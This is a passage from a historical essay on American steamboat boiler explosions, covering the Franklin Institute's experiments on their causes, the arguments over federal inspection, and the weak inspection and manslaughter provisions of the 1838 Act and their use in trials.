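The figure of 906 psi was calculated from small samples, and a real boiler might behave quite differently. It held several thousand pounds of water, which could absorb much of the heat if it had time. Very hot metal also keeps water off its surface with a film of steam, which is why drops skate across a hot stove. The water may boil slowly until the metal is cool enough for the water to touch it, and then boil violently. The inventor Jacob Perkins described experiments on how hot iron evaporates water in *An account of certain new facts* (1832). The Royal Society in London heard the paper but declined to print it in full.

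The Institute therefore refuted only the half of the flash theory that blamed hot steam. Red-hot iron might still cause an explosion. Invention & Technology overstates the water-injection result by saying it refuted the belief that overheated metal would turn added water into explosive steam. The historian John Burke, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, is more careful and says the Institute disproved the theory for "hot and unsaturated steam".

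Burke also says the experimenters proved that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and then explode. Even when hot iron releases hydrogen from steam, the oxygen bonds to the iron, so the hydrogen has little to burn with. After these tests, a captain or engineer who blamed an explosion on hydrogen had very little evidence for the claim.

### Bursting boilers in a quarry

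The committee took larger boilers to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia to burst them. In one trial the experimenters raised the steam pressure gradually until the boiler exploded, which contradicted the western belief that only a sudden surge was dangerous. The quarry trials also showed that a boiler could burst with plenty of water in it, so an engineer who truthfully said his water had been high enough might still have let the pressure climb too far.

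The trials could not establish what had happened on any particular boat. After a set of boilers burst in 1838, three men whom the engineer Charles Hinman called "very learned gentlemen" concluded that the pressure had risen gradually and that there had been enough water. Hinman disagreed. He thought the water had foamed, causing the boat's engineer to misjudge its level. He promised to "carefully avoid the tide of theory entirely" and rely on practical knowledge.

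Hinman was rude about theory, but his objection was good. Foam from the taps that engineers used to check the water level could look like water, and the Institute's own team criticised the taps as inadequate. The quarry trials had shown that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, but Hinman's opponents still had to show that it had burst this one. Foaming also makes honest testimony less reliable, such as that of the dying engineer of the *Oronoko*, who said that his water had been safe.

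### The metal that melted too late

French law already required boilers to carry plates of fusible alloy. Bernhardt describes them as squares of lead and tin, eight to ten inches across and less than a sixth of an inch thick, that covered one-inch holes in the boiler. If a plate got too hot, it melted and steam escaped with a loud blast.

The plates could in principle detect two dangers. When a boiler contains enough water, the temperature of its steam rises with the pressure, from about 344 degrees at 110 psi to about 388 degrees at 200 psi, so an alloy that melts at a known temperature works as a pressure alarm. If the alloy sits on a flue, it can also detect overheated metal that water no longer covers, even while the steam pressure is still low, which a safety valve cannot do.

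Bache wrote in 1831 that people could rely on the plates. He then tested them in 13 experiments, and in the sixth a plate held past the temperature at which its alloy became fully liquid. The next three experiments had a similar problem. Bache worked out that the steam was squeezing the more liquid part of the alloy out through the hole. The part left behind melted at a higher temperature and behaved like wet sand, so it could still block the steam.

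Most mixtures of lead and tin soften over a range of temperatures, but one melts sharply at 361 degrees, the temperature of steam at about 140 psi. If the maker adds more lead to raise the melting point, the metal passes through a slushy stage, partly liquid and partly solid, and steam pressure can separate the two. Thicker plugs, which a recent French rule required, did not solve the problem.

Bache's remedy was to put the alloy in a closed metal case, so that it was exposed to the heat of the steam but not its pressure. French scientists had similarly protected their thermometers in sealed gun barrels. The experiments had shown that a safety device required by French law could fail under the conditions it was meant for, and had produced a practical repair. Other problems with the alloy, such as oxidation, appeared later when inventors tried to use it repeatedly.

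### Johnson's work on iron

A second subcommittee, under Johnson, studied the strength of boiler metals. He built a machine that could pull heated samples apart, and tested cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper. Invention & Technology says nobody in the United States had attempted this kind of research before. The Institute submitted his report in 1837, the year after its report on explosions.

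Tests on hot metal mattered because a metal that was strong when cold could be much weaker in a working boiler. Engineers disagreed about whether copper or iron was safer, and the answer depended partly on temperature. According to figures engineers later used, copper loses a quarter of its strength at 550 degrees and half at 810.

Johnson also compared iron from different sources, and the Franklin Institute printed the results in its journal in the second half of 1837. Bars made from "white" pig iron were the strongest, but bars from two kinds of gray pig were less than 2 percent weaker. William Fairbairn's weakest British plate was about 12 percent below his average. If both sets of tests are a fair guide, a single bad plate was a greater risk to a boilermaker than a poor choice among these kinds of pig iron.

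Johnson worked out how steam pulls on the ends of a boiler as well. The steam pushes on each end with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the end, and the iron around the circumference has to hold it. For a plain cylinder this gives

pressure × π × diameter² ÷ 4 = stress × π × diameter × plate thickness,

so that

stress = (pressure × diameter) ÷ (4 × plate thickness).

Steam pushing on the ends of a boiler puts half as much stress on the wall as steam pushing outward on the sides, which can split the boiler along its length. At 110 psi, the quarter-inch wall of a boiler 42 inches in diameter carries 4,620 pounds per square inch lengthwise and 9,240 around its circumference, so the lengthwise seams need to be the strongest. The ends were still a danger, because the steam pushes on a solid 42-inch end with a force of about 76 tons, and early boilermakers often made the ends of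 cast iron. Langlois and colleagues say that wrought iron replaced it only around 1850, once makers had learned to shape it properly.

### Was Bache looking for causes or building a device?

Bernhardt argues that by 1831 Bache had designed the Institute's whole programme to produce one device that would sense heat and replace the ordinary safety valve. Historians usually describe the programme more broadly, as a search for causes. The subtitle of Sinclair's *Early research at the Franklin Institute* (1966), for example, calls it an "investigation into the causes of steam boiler explosions".

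His best evidence is an article Bache published in April 1831, near the start of the work. Bache proposed propping a safety valve open above a plate of fusible alloy. The plate would hold the steam in until the alloy melted, and the escaping steam would then warn everyone aboard. The captain could close the valve with a key and save enough steam to reach the shore. Bache wanted the device where passengers could see it, because an engineer would pay more attention if he knew they could catch him being careless.

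Bernhardt then explains how Bache could combine the experiments to choose a safe temperature. The boiler's strength set the highest pressure it could bear, and Johnson's work on red-hot iron showed how much steam overheated flues might produce. The alloy would sound the alarm before the boiler reached the safe temperature. Bernhardt estimates that nearly 20 percent of the work was on the alloy. He also notes that in 1836 Bache published his own device, with the alloy in a tube that reached down to the flue. It closely resembled an 1832 design by Cadwallader Evans, whose safety guard the Treasury later promoted.

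This is good evidence that Bache wanted a heat alarm from early on and that this shaped many of his experiments. It is weaker evidence that the alarm was his only goal. Bernhardt acknowledges that the published reports never state the strategy and that he reconstructed it from the experiments. Most of the unpublished Treasury letters he uses date from the 1850s, so they are better evidence of what officials later did with the alloy than of what Bache intended in 1831. The hydrogen test and the comparison of pig irons also make more sense as parts of a wider inquiry. The committee recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties, which is far more than it needed to promote an alarm.

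If Bernhardt is even partly right, the programme was biased towards heat. Bache treated heat as the underlying cause of explosions and pressure as its result, whereas many practical engineers started with pressure and the strength of the iron. A heat alarm could warn of an overheated flue, but it did not address the weakness of a flue that was too thin.

### Who read the results

The House received the findings in 1836 with the *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury*. The Franklin Institute printed the first part that year, in 84 pages with six plates of illustrations. It also published the work in its journal, but Langlois and colleagues report that the separate printing ran to only 500 copies and that few people on the rivers knew about it. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, Brockman's book on the 1838 law, lists an open letter and steam textbooks by Renwick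 and Ward among scientists' responses.

A decade later, Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, prepared a new report on boiler explosions for the Senate, with long extracts from the Institute's work. The report is dated 30 December 1848, but the government issued it in 1849, so sources give both years. The government printed 10,000 copies of the 184-page report. Langlois and colleagues suggest that 1849 was a turning point in popular understanding of steam and boilers.

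With that many copies, far more people could have read the findings, but engineers may not have read them or been able to follow them. Bernhardt says the Institute's final report was technically difficult and read like an extended set of laboratory notes. Thomas Haldeman, the captain who later saw the *Knoxville* explode, told Congress in 1830 that "scarcely one engineer in twenty" could do the calculation for a safety valve. In 1838 another witness said that fewer than one in ten engineers understood both theory and practice. Both figures were impressions rather than survey results, and Haldeman's may have been low because he wanted better-educated engineers.

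The calculation Haldeman had in mind is fairly simple. A weight usually held the valve shut through a lever. Suppose the valve is 4 inches across, so steam pushes on about 12.6 square inches. The valve sits 4 inches from the lever's hinge, and a 100-pound weight hangs 40 inches from the hinge. The lever multiplies the weight by ten, so it presses on the valve with 1,000 pounds of force. If we ignore the lever's own weight, the valve opens at 1,000 ÷ 12.6, or about 80 psi. Hanging another 50 pounds in the same place raises that to about 120 psi. An engineer who could not work this out did not know how much pressure he was adding when he put more weight on the lever, and he was unlikely to get much from tables of steam temperatures.

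By the late 1830s, scientists understood several parts of the hazard that many boiler operators did not. Langlois and colleagues describe practitioners as "remarkably ignorant" of why low water led to explosions. On most days, following the rule to keep the water up was enough, even for an engineer who did not know how a flue fails.

The explanation mattered once something had gone wrong, or when crews followed the rule but still ran at high pressure. An engineer who believed that only sudden surges burst boilers saw nothing wrong with a steady 200 psi as long as he had plenty of water. The quarry trials had shown that he was wrong. If he trusted his taps completely, he might not suspect that foam was coming out of them instead of water. Correcting these beliefs required no new discoveries, but someone had to explain the existing ones to engineers in terms they could use on a boat.

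Even people who read about boilers kept returning to theories that the Institute had tested. Scientific American's *Explosive Waters* had to explain to a correspondent that gas in a boiler could not explode unless something ignited it. It then suggested that water had struck overheated metal, the half of the flash theory that the Institute had left open. In March 1872, The Manufacturer and Builder's *Fallacious Theories of Boiler Explosions* was still arguing against the theory that electricity caused explosions.

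Even with better science, investigators could not always identify the cause of a particular explosion. Edward Marten, a British engineer, presented a count of 1,046 boiler explosions to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in 1866. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them.

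## The arguments for and against federal inspection before 1838

Opponents of federal inspection cited this uncertainty about causes, but their main argument was that nobody had a stronger reason to prevent a boiler explosion than the boat's owner.

### Whether owners had reason enough to be careful

In a March 1840 report that the U.S. Congress printed, the Senate Committee on Commerce described and rejected the argument that a law was unnecessary. According to this argument, owners would pay for whatever prevented explosions, because an explosion wrecks the boat and frightens away customers. Captains, pilots and engineers would be careful for their own sakes, because they were on board.

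Owners did stand to lose a lot from explosions. Multiplying the explosion rates in Langlois and colleagues by their traffic figures gives 12 explosions on the western rivers in 1836. If the boats averaged 200 tons, as the Senate committee assumed for boats nationwide, about one boat in 25 had an explosion that year.

But the main danger to the boat was different from the main danger to its passengers. The committee counted 41 accidents on western waters in 1839. In 21 of them the boat hit a snag, a sunken tree fixed in the riverbed, and only four were explosions. The explosions caused 39 of the 46 deaths. The committee's longer list of 272 American accidents shows the same pattern less strongly, with 8.6 deaths per explosion and 1.6 per snagging. An owner could therefore protect his boat sensibly by worrying about snags first, and still spend too little on the boilers that were the greater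 danger to his passengers.

An owner who bought a better boiler also had little time to recover the money. White puts the average life of an early steamboat at about two years, so the boiler might well be lost with the boat.

The committee gave other reasons. Insurance, it wrote, "diminishes their hazard, without abating that of the public". Owners worked through agents, who might treat a good dividend as proof of good management. Engineers got used to danger and stopped noticing it. A part-owner also had less reason to supervise the crew closely, because he would do all the work but share the benefit with the other owners. Langlois and colleagues suggest that ownership became more concentrated over the period and that this improved safety. But their table shows that ownership became less concentrated in the 1830s. The share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 percent in 1830 to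 almost 32 percent in 1840, and only later fell.

An owner who could not judge engineers' knowledge could still compare their wages, so the one who asked for less tended to get the job. An owner who paid for skill had higher costs than his rivals and could not easily charge more, since passengers saw no difference. Engineers in Cincinnati complained in the early 1840s that low pay "must finally drive all good men from the ranks", and wanted boards of practical engineers to examine candidates. Bernhardt also describes a proposal from an army major, Charles Mapes, for a national academy that would give young engineers a salary, a uniform and buttons with a national insignia.

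Owners did hire unqualified men, as a captain had told Congress in 1830. Established engineers would also have benefited from keeping newcomers out, especially if they sat on the boards themselves, so there was reason to be careful about who ran the examinations.

The best evidence for the self-interest argument is that travel became safer without a federal law. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.022 in 1837, and they describe safety as improving steadily from the start. Nobody could have used this evidence at the time, because historians worked out the mileage only in the twentieth century.

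The improvement was not steady, though. The rate had dropped to 0.009 by 1832 and then almost tripled, to 0.026 in 1836. Dividing by person-miles also makes the record look better than it was, because boats were carrying more people per ton. Per 10,000 tons, there were about 3.5 explosions in 1825, 0.5 in 1832 and 2.0 in 1838. These rates rest on small numbers (two explosions in 1832 and 14 in 1838), and some of the rise may come from better reporting. Still, a congressman in early 1838 had good grounds for thinking that things were getting worse.

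### The safety barges

Supporters of inspection argued that passengers could not judge a boiler, so they could not reward an owner who bought a good one. William Redfield, who opposed regulation, had helped to sell a way of travelling that did not require passengers to judge the boiler. In the mid-1820s, after several explosions had frightened travellers around New York, his company put two "safety barges" on the Hudson, the *Lady Clinton* and the *Lady Van Rensselaer*. The barges had cabins and saloons but no engine, and the steamers *Commerce* and *Swiftsure* towed them between New York and Albany, keeping passengers a safe distance from the boilers.

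This was a very fair test of the market, because a passenger could see from the wharf that his boat had no boiler. He did not need to know the thickness of the plate or trust an advertisement. The barges were popular while the explosions were recent. Then confidence returned, and travellers went back to the ordinary steamboats, which were faster. By the end of the decade the company had given up the passenger service. Redfield used the idea of towing to build a successful freight business.

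Safety therefore sold only while people were frightened. Passengers may have reasonably accepted a small risk to avoid a slow trip. The eastern boats they returned to mostly ran at low pressure, and Redfield's figures suggested that few passengers died on them. Passengers may also have simply stopped thinking about explosions once newspapers stopped covering them. The end of the service fits both explanations.

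The barges are weaker evidence about the West. Towing a second hull against the Mississippi current would have slowed a steamboat greatly and used much of its power. The barges also left the crew beside the boiler. And they didn't show that passengers would pay for a stronger boiler on an ordinary steamboat, where they couldn't see the difference. A certificate from an inspector they trusted might have helped them identify the boats with stronger boilers.

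### Redfield's objection to certificates

Redfield thought people would trust the inspector too much. He argued that regulation "would do more harm than good, by alleviating owners of responsibility". The House printed his argument in a document of the session that began in December 1838, after the first federal act became law. The argument still applies to any inspection scheme.

The argument that inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility assumes that they felt responsible before inspection, which is the self-interest argument, and that a certificate would replace their care instead of adding to it. An owner might stop checking his boiler once an official had approved it, and after an explosion he could show the certificate to a jury in his defense.

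Congress could write a law that stopped owners from using a certificate as a defence before a jury, but it could not so easily make them keep checking their boilers. An inspector saw a boiler a few times a year at most, while rust, mud and overheating weakened it on every trip. If he was also careless, passengers would be worse off than before, because the certificate would make them feel safe. The Senate committee reported in 1840 that some inspectors under the new act had issued certificates without going aboard, roughly as Redfield had feared. The committee concluded that inspection should be stricter and that inspectors who gave false certificates should be punished.

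An Illinois bill that passed the state's lower house on 20 July 1837, now in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, proposed to regulate steamboats without certificates or inspectors. It required owners to keep "a substantial and sufficient engine" and a competent crew, and made them and the master pay for any harm that followed if they did not. If someone died because of the neglect, the officers on watch were guilty of manslaughter. A master whose racing killed someone could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill left responsibility with owners and officers, as Redfield wanted. But it did not define a "sufficient" boiler, so nobody would know whether an owner had complied until the boiler burst.

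The bill required a boat carrying gunpowder to warn passengers with printed cards in the cabin and elsewhere, but the boat did not have to tell them the steam pressure or the age of the boilers.

### Could anyone write a sensible rule without knowing the cause?

Opponents also said that Congress could not prevent explosions until somebody knew what caused them, and that any rule would be a guess. Some supporters of regulation agreed, which is partly why the Treasury paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments.

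The objection was correct for some rules but not others. Instructions to the engineer depend on a theory of what happens inside the boiler. The 1838 Act told crews to open the safety valve when they stopped, but the Senate committee wrote in 1840 that doing so without also pumping in water "tends to produce the very effect it was designed to prevent". Congress had guessed in this case, and may have made some stops more dangerous.

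A strength test needs much less theory. If an inspector fills a boiler with water, raises the pressure well above its working level and sees a seam open, the boiler is too weak, whatever might eventually have burst it. Invention & Technology reports that Philadelphia's city committee, long before the experiments, recommended testing boilers as gunsmiths tested barrels, even though it had reached no firm conclusion about why boilers exploded. The committee also wanted two safety valves on each boiler, with one locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. For boilers that exploded anyway, it wanted a weak wall or roof that would direct the force away from people, as in a gunpowder mill.

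Bernhardt's date of 1824 for this committee is probably too late, because he names the inventor Jacob Perkins as a member, and Perkins moved to England in 1819.

A committee of the British House of Commons had taken up the same problem in May 1817, after a steamboat blew up at Norwich. The engineer Bryan Donkin had gone there as a volunteer to investigate. His testimony, in the *Abstract of Evidence before a Select Committee of the House of Commons*, covered the dangers of cast-iron boiler ends and high-pressure engines. Cast iron is brittle and can break without first stretching or leaking. The committee recommended that boats be licensed, that boilermakers use wrought iron or copper, that inspectors pressure-test boilers, and that each boiler have two safety valves set to open at the highest pressure allowed.

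Americans who cited Britain as a country with working rules were mistaken, however. Parliament did not turn these recommendations into a general safety law. According to Hebert's *On The Prevention Of Accidents From Explosion*, another committee produced two reports in 1831 with no better result. Hebert also describes rules that the Dublin Steam Packet Company had adopted for itself. Parliament did not require regular surveys of passenger steamers until 1846.

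An opponent of regulation could have cited Britain, which had hardly any steamboat law and far fewer deaths from explosions. The Senate committee's figures give 77 deaths in a British fleet of about 800 steamers and 886 in an American fleet of about 1,000, or roughly nine times as many deaths per boat in the United States. But the committee also understood that English boats used only low-pressure engines. Western boats could not switch to those without giving up the light, powerful engines that got them upstream.

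French law required two safety valves, one of them locked, and two plates of fusible alloy that melted at different temperatures, the larger with four times the area of the smaller. Officials supervised the equipment and tested boilers under pressure. The Senate committee credited this code with keeping French accidents low, but the totals it compared were British and American, and France had different rivers and traffic. The French code showed that a government could inspect steamboats without ending their use. It was weaker evidence that every requirement worked, since the Franklin Institute had found that the fusible plates could fail.

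### Eleven states on one voyage

States could act without settling any argument about the powers of Congress. Invention & Technology lists Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin (then a territory) as following Alabama's example in the decade after 1826. The state laws covered only travel within each state, and the magazine calls them virtually ineffective.

A boat going from Pittsburgh to New Orleans passed along or through 11 states. Bernhardt repeats a claim that a boat could pass through ten in the lower Mississippi region alone, but only six border the river below the mouth of the Ohio. A boat that broke an Illinois rule on Monday could be in Tennessee by the end of the week, with its owners in Pennsylvania and its witnesses scattered among several river towns. The men who wrote the Illinois bill plainly knew this, since they ordered the state to publish the bill in newspapers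 outside Illinois, in St. Louis, Louisville and Cincinnati.

A state with a major port could in principle have inspected boilers itself. Louisiana, for example, could have inspected them at the wharf in New Orleans, where almost every boat on the lower river stopped. But a port with strict inspections risked losing trade to a more lenient one, and a state that turned away boats from other states would soon have had to defend itself in federal court.

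### Private property and the power of Congress

*Gently Down the Stream (2002)*, a Harvard student's paper on the steamboat laws, ranks doubts about federal power as the most serious obstacle Congress faced. Opponents said that a steamboat was private property, which the Constitution protected. They also said that Congress had only the powers listed in the Constitution, and that safety was not among them.

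The claim that inspection violated owners' property rights was weak by the 1820s. The Steerage Act of 1819 had already limited how many passengers private ships could carry. Like that limit, boiler inspection did not take property away from its owner.

The claim about federal power was stronger. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Supreme Court held that this included navigation. Aaron Ogden ran a ferry between New Jersey and New York under a licence from the New York steamboat monopoly. Thomas Gibbons, his former partner, ran a rival boat under a federal licence for the coasting trade. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the federal licence prevailed over the monopoly. If Congress could license a steamboat to travel between states, it could presumably set conditions for the licence.

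But opponents could also quote Marshall's opinion, which listed "inspection laws" and "health laws of every description" among the powers the states had kept. Marshall was thinking mainly of inspections of goods, and he added that Congress might reach some of the same subjects when using its own powers. Opponents could still argue that checking boilers for passengers' safety looked more like a state health law than a trade regulation. The best answer was that states had tried and could not control boats that crossed their borders.

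White treats President Andrew Jackson's veto of the Maysville Road in 1830 as a sign of how far Americans would let the federal government go. The comparison with steamboat inspection is only partly useful, because Jackson objected to spending national money on a road that lay inside Kentucky. Inspection cost much less and concerned boats that travelled between states, so a person could support both the veto and inspection, as Jackson did.

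### Two bills that failed

The *Aetna*, one of the few eastern boats with high-pressure boilers, exploded in New York harbor on 15 May 1824, killing more than a third of the 34 people aboard. According to Brockman, the House responded four days later by considering whether to refuse navigation papers to any boat that ran at high pressure. Samuel Vinton, a congressman from Ohio, said that a terrified country "demands, at our hands, security for the future".

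A ban on high-pressure steam would have justified the fear that regulation would slow the settling of the West. The House was considering such a ban, which would have stopped boats that Ohio's own farmers depended on. The argument was much less convincing against a pressure test or a second safety valve, which cost an owner some money and perhaps a day in port. People who said that "regulation" would hold back the West often treated these different rules as the same.

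The House Committee on Commerce attached a bill "for the security of passengers" to its *Report of the Committee on Commerce*. The committee's recommendations were milder than a ban, and according to Bernhardt, it took them word for word from the British report of 1817. The session ended on 27 May, 12 days after the explosion, and the bill failed for lack of time. The following year, Secretary of the Treasury William Crawford advised that any law going beyond fines would do more harm than good.

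The steamboat *Helen McGregor* had about 410 passengers aboard when she exploded in February 1830, according to the National Intelligencer's *Horrible Disaster*. In May, the House asked the Treasury to investigate. Steamboat owners told the Treasury's two investigators that explosions were none of the government's business.

On 18 May 1832, a House committee reported its findings and a new bill to the U.S. House. Under the bill, the federal government would have paid for inspections, so inspectors would not have depended on fees from the owners they were judging. The bill would also have forbidden crews to build up steam during a stop without feeding enough water into the boiler. Congress could have adopted this rule without settling why low water led to explosions, and boats could have complied by using a "doctor" pump. The bill was in some ways better than the 1838 act, but the House did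 not pass it.

The timing may have hurt the 1832 bill. According to Langlois and colleagues, two explosions killed four people on the western rivers that year, the fewest deaths per person-mile of any year before the 1838 Act. Bernhardt cites the economist David Denault, who thought that politicians get no credit when safety improves without them but take the blame if they do nothing and an accident follows. On that view, the best time to pass a bill was just after a famous disaster, and the last one had happened two years earlier.

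### Presidents and parties

President Jackson asked for a law in his message to Congress on 3 December 1833. He blamed steamboat accidents largely on "criminal negligence" by crews and recommended "precautionary and penal legislation", meaning rules to prevent accidents and punishment after them. That May, the *Lioness* had blown up on the Red River and killed Josiah Johnston, a senator from Louisiana. His death made the danger of steamboats more immediate to the members of Congress who would vote on a law, but gunpowder in the cargo had caused the explosion, so it did not support the case for inspecting boilers.

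In 1837, President Martin Van Buren suggested regulating steamboats through "severe provisions connected with their customhouse papers". Steamboats already needed federal papers to trade, and customs officers already worked in the ports, so Congress could make a safe boiler a condition of the papers. This also helped with the constitutional objection, because it tied the new rule to a power Congress had used for decades.

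Langlois and colleagues say that the early supporters of regulation tended to be Whigs and its opponents Democrats. These labels fit the later debates better than the bills of 1824 and 1832, since the Whig party formed only around 1834. Whigs generally wanted the federal government to do more for the economy, while Democrats distrusted federal officials and preferred to punish negligence after the fact, a position close to Redfield's. But Jackson and Van Buren, both Democrats, asked Congress to prevent accidents as well as punish negligence.

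At Van Buren's urging, the Senate passed a bill in January 1838. The House did nothing with it until the *Moselle* exploded in April.

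## The 1838 Act, with inspection that lacked a standard and negligence presumed

The Senate's bill became federal law on 7 July 1838, about ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded, as the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act has 13 sections and fills about two pages of the statute book. It provided for inspection of boats, prison for crew members whose negligence killed someone, and a rule that made it easier to sue owners.

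Brockmann's *Introduction—The Draft Bill* describes a "sloppy X" through lines 7 to 12 of the seventh section of the draft that the Senate considered in January 1838. The blurb for his book on the Act, on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, says the Franklin Institute's investigators produced an effective bill that lost a key segment in this way. Whatever those lines contained, the finished Act lacks most of the minimum standards the Institute had recommended. It sets no limit on steam pressure, no thickness for boiler plate and no test for a boiler's strength. It also lacks the 1832 bill's publicly paid inspectors and its rule on feeding water during stops.

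The rule on civil suits, section 13 of the Act, may have been a late addition. Chief Justice Salmon Chase suggested this in *The Highland Light*, a case he heard in the federal circuit court in Maryland in 1867. Section 6 made owners and masters pay for passengers' property if they had failed to hire skilled engineers and a boiler exploded. Section 13 covered injuries to people as well as property, and any harmful escape of steam. Chase thought section 13 made section 6 redundant, so Congress had probably amended the bill before passing it. His inference is sensible, but he drew it from the text alone, 29 years later.

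### What owners and crews had to do

Every owner had to enrol his steamboat again by 1 October 1838 and take out a new licence. To keep the licence, he needed a new hull certificate every 12 months and a new boiler certificate every six. The federal district judge appointed the inspectors, who gave the owner two copies of each boiler certificate. The owner had to deliver one to the customs officer who issued licences and post the other on the boat "for the information of the public".

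| Duty | Boats it applied to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Have a licence | All steamboats | $500 for each violation |
| Have the hull and boilers inspected | All steamboats | Loss of the licence, and $500 |
| Open the safety valve when stopping | All steamboats | $200 |
| Carry two or three small boats, each holding at least 20 people | Boats at sea, on the Great Lakes and on Lake Champlain | $300 |
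| Carry a fire engine and hose | Boats at sea, on the Great Lakes and on Lake Champlain | $300 |
| Steer with iron rods or chains instead of ropes | All steamboats | $300 |
| Show signal lights at night | All steamboats | $200 |

Anyone who reported a violation could claim half the penalty. A deckhand who informed on a captain for keeping the valve shut could in principle have earned $100, though he would probably have lost his job.

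The posted certificate was a new way of communicating hazards. Apart from the boilers' age, it gave only the inspector's opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use". The inspector did not have to state how much pressure the boilers could bear or how they had been examined.

River steamboats did not have to carry lifeboats. The Act required iron rods and chains because a fire could burn through a steering rope and leave the boat out of control. Owners did not take this rule very seriously. When the *Lexington* caught fire on Long Island Sound in January 1840, killing about 150 people, a steering rope gave way as its pilot tried to turn towards the shore. The boat had iron rods along most of its length but still used rope at the wheel and the stern. The pilot told the coroner, "I never saw a boat steered wholly with rods and chains." He also said that the smoke would have driven him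 from the wheel even if the boat had carried chains.

### Five dollars for a certificate

Stein calls the Act's rules "loosely worded" in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992). The rule on boilers required "a thorough examination" but did not explain what that involved. The owner paid each inspector $5 for the examination, and according to Langlois and colleagues, these fees were the inspectors' only income from the job.

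Suppose a captain asks an inspector for a boiler certificate the day before his boat leaves. To inspect the boilers properly, the inspector has to wait for them to cool and drain, then climb inside with a lamp and look for rust, cracked rivet holes and sagging flues. This might take all day, and he earns $5. If he just asks the captain about the boilers and signs, he earns the same $5 in a few minutes and has time to visit several more boats. The captain also prefers this, because his boat makes no money while its boilers are cold.

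A careful inspector who refused to approve boilers because of a bad flue could still claim his fee, since the Act made the owner pay whatever the result. But the judge could appoint more than one inspector, so the owner might go to someone else next time. With two boiler inspections and one hull inspection a year, each boat was worth $15 a year to an inspector. Losing the business of 20 boats would reduce a strict inspector's income by $300 a year.

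A careless inspector risked little. The 1840 Senate report noted that the law did not punish inspectors for false certificates, even by removing them. If a boiler burst months after an inspector had approved it, he could say that it had been sound at the time. Benjamin Silliman, a chemist at Yale, had warned in 1838 that the inspectors' pay was so low that steamboat companies would buy them. Bernhardt quotes a later comment that the old inspectors "never gave [steamboat owners] any trouble", but also reports that some conscientious inspectors did climb into the boilers.

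Nobody was responsible for checking the inspectors' work. Judges appointed them but did not supervise them, and there was no central board. Customs officers could see whether an owner had a certificate but could not easily tell whether it was true, and Bernhardt says their service was mainly concerned with tariffs and smuggling. He cites the economist David Denault's finding that by 1848 many inspectors owed their posts to political favours and treated them as jobs for life. One writer of the time wanted two witnesses at every boiler inspection.

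It was also hard to find good inspectors. The Senate committee believed that only a few places had fully competent men. The Act excluded anyone with an interest in making steam engines, boilers or other steamboat machinery. This was a reasonable precaution, because a boilermaker might approve his own work and reject a competitor's, but it ruled out many of the people who could judge a riveted seam. Oddly, the Act did not exclude people who owned shares in steamboats. Working engineers also understood boilers, but they depended on steamboat owners for employment.

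Even an honest expert could not see every defect. A boilermaker who punched misaligned rivet holes and then forced the rivets in could weaken the joint without leaving any visible sign. The committee thought that only a hydrostatic test, which puts the boiler under water pressure, could reveal such defects. Inspectors seldom or never used the test because the law did not require it. Without it, a man inside a boiler could not tell how much pressure a seam would bear, but he could still find rust or a burnt flue, so Langlois and colleagues go too far when they call visual inspection alone "essentially useless".

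The committee proposed testing every boiler at three times its maximum working pressure. This would have been too severe for many western boats, since it would have brought a new standard-size boiler rated at 110 psi to the point of bursting. A test at lower pressure could still have exposed the weakest boilers without ruining good ones.

The committee's other proposals were better. It wanted inspectors to receive larger fees through the customs collector, and it wanted gauges showing the steam pressure and water level where passengers could read them. Passengers would have learned far more from the gauges than from a certificate up to six months old. Congress did not adopt the plan. In February 1848 the House Committee on Commerce reported another bill on inspection, *A Bill Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh*, but inspectors did not have to test boilers under pressure until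 the 1852 law took effect.

### Manslaughter

Section 12 applied to any captain, engineer, pilot or other crew member whose "misconduct, negligence, or inattention" killed someone on board. A court could sentence him to up to ten years at hard labour. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had meant any harm.

*United States v. Taylor*, which the federal circuit court in Ohio heard in April 1851, shows how difficult it was to prove negligence. The *Virginia* had exploded at a landing on the Ohio River in March 1849, and the government charged her engineer, John Taylor. About an hour before the explosion, the pilot had found him sitting near the engines, reading a pamphlet, and remarked that the boat was going faster than usual. Witnesses also said that someone had hung a three-pound wrench on the lever of the safety valve.

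The wrench made little difference. The valve was about 3.5 inches across and sat four inches from the hinge of a lever about 33 inches long. Three pounds at the end of the lever therefore pressed on the valve with about 25 pounds of force, which raised its opening pressure from 127 psi to about 130. Sound boilers of the *Virginia*'s size should have held nearly 400 psi. Low water was a more likely cause, and Taylor was responsible for keeping the water up.

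Taylor's lawyers said the boat had probably tipped on the rocky shore, leaving some of the flues without water. They cited John Locke's report on the *Moselle* and Walter Johnson's work on red-hot iron. Research meant to prevent explosions helped the defence argue that this one might have been an accident. Justice John McLean told the jury there was no evidence the boat had tipped, but it still acquitted Taylor.

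The prosecutor had complained that he had to rely on evidence from people on board, who had usually died in the explosion. The pilot, the only witness from the *Virginia*'s last trip, was a poor witness on whether the boat had tipped because he had brought it in to the landing himself.

Two years later, Captain Charles Farnham stood trial in New York over the 1852 explosion of the *Reindeer* at a Hudson River dock. In *United States v. Farnham*, the government argued that he should have had the safety valve opened when the boat stopped. His lawyers replied that opening the furnace doors reduced the steam better on a boat burning coal. They also relied on an inspection certificate that suggested the boiler could bear 50 psi.

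Judge Samuel Betts rejected both arguments. He said the certificate was only advice because inspectors had no authority to limit the pressure or to test a boiler by steam or water. Captains had to open the valve as Congress had ordered, even if engineers knew a better method. He added that opening it might be especially necessary when the water was low. But if the Senate committee's warning about this rule was right, opening the valve with low water and no working pump could cause an explosion, and a captain who kept it shut could be penalized.

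To convict of manslaughter, the jury had to find both that the valve rule had been broken and that the closed valve had caused the explosion. If they could not decide on the cause, they had to acquit. They asked the judge to explain the law again but still could not agree, and he discharged them. The engineer of the *St. Louis* had also won an acquittal after the explosion of May 1850. These three cases are too few to give a conviction rate, but they show why a crew member might not have worried much about section 12.

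### Did the law presume that engineers were guilty?
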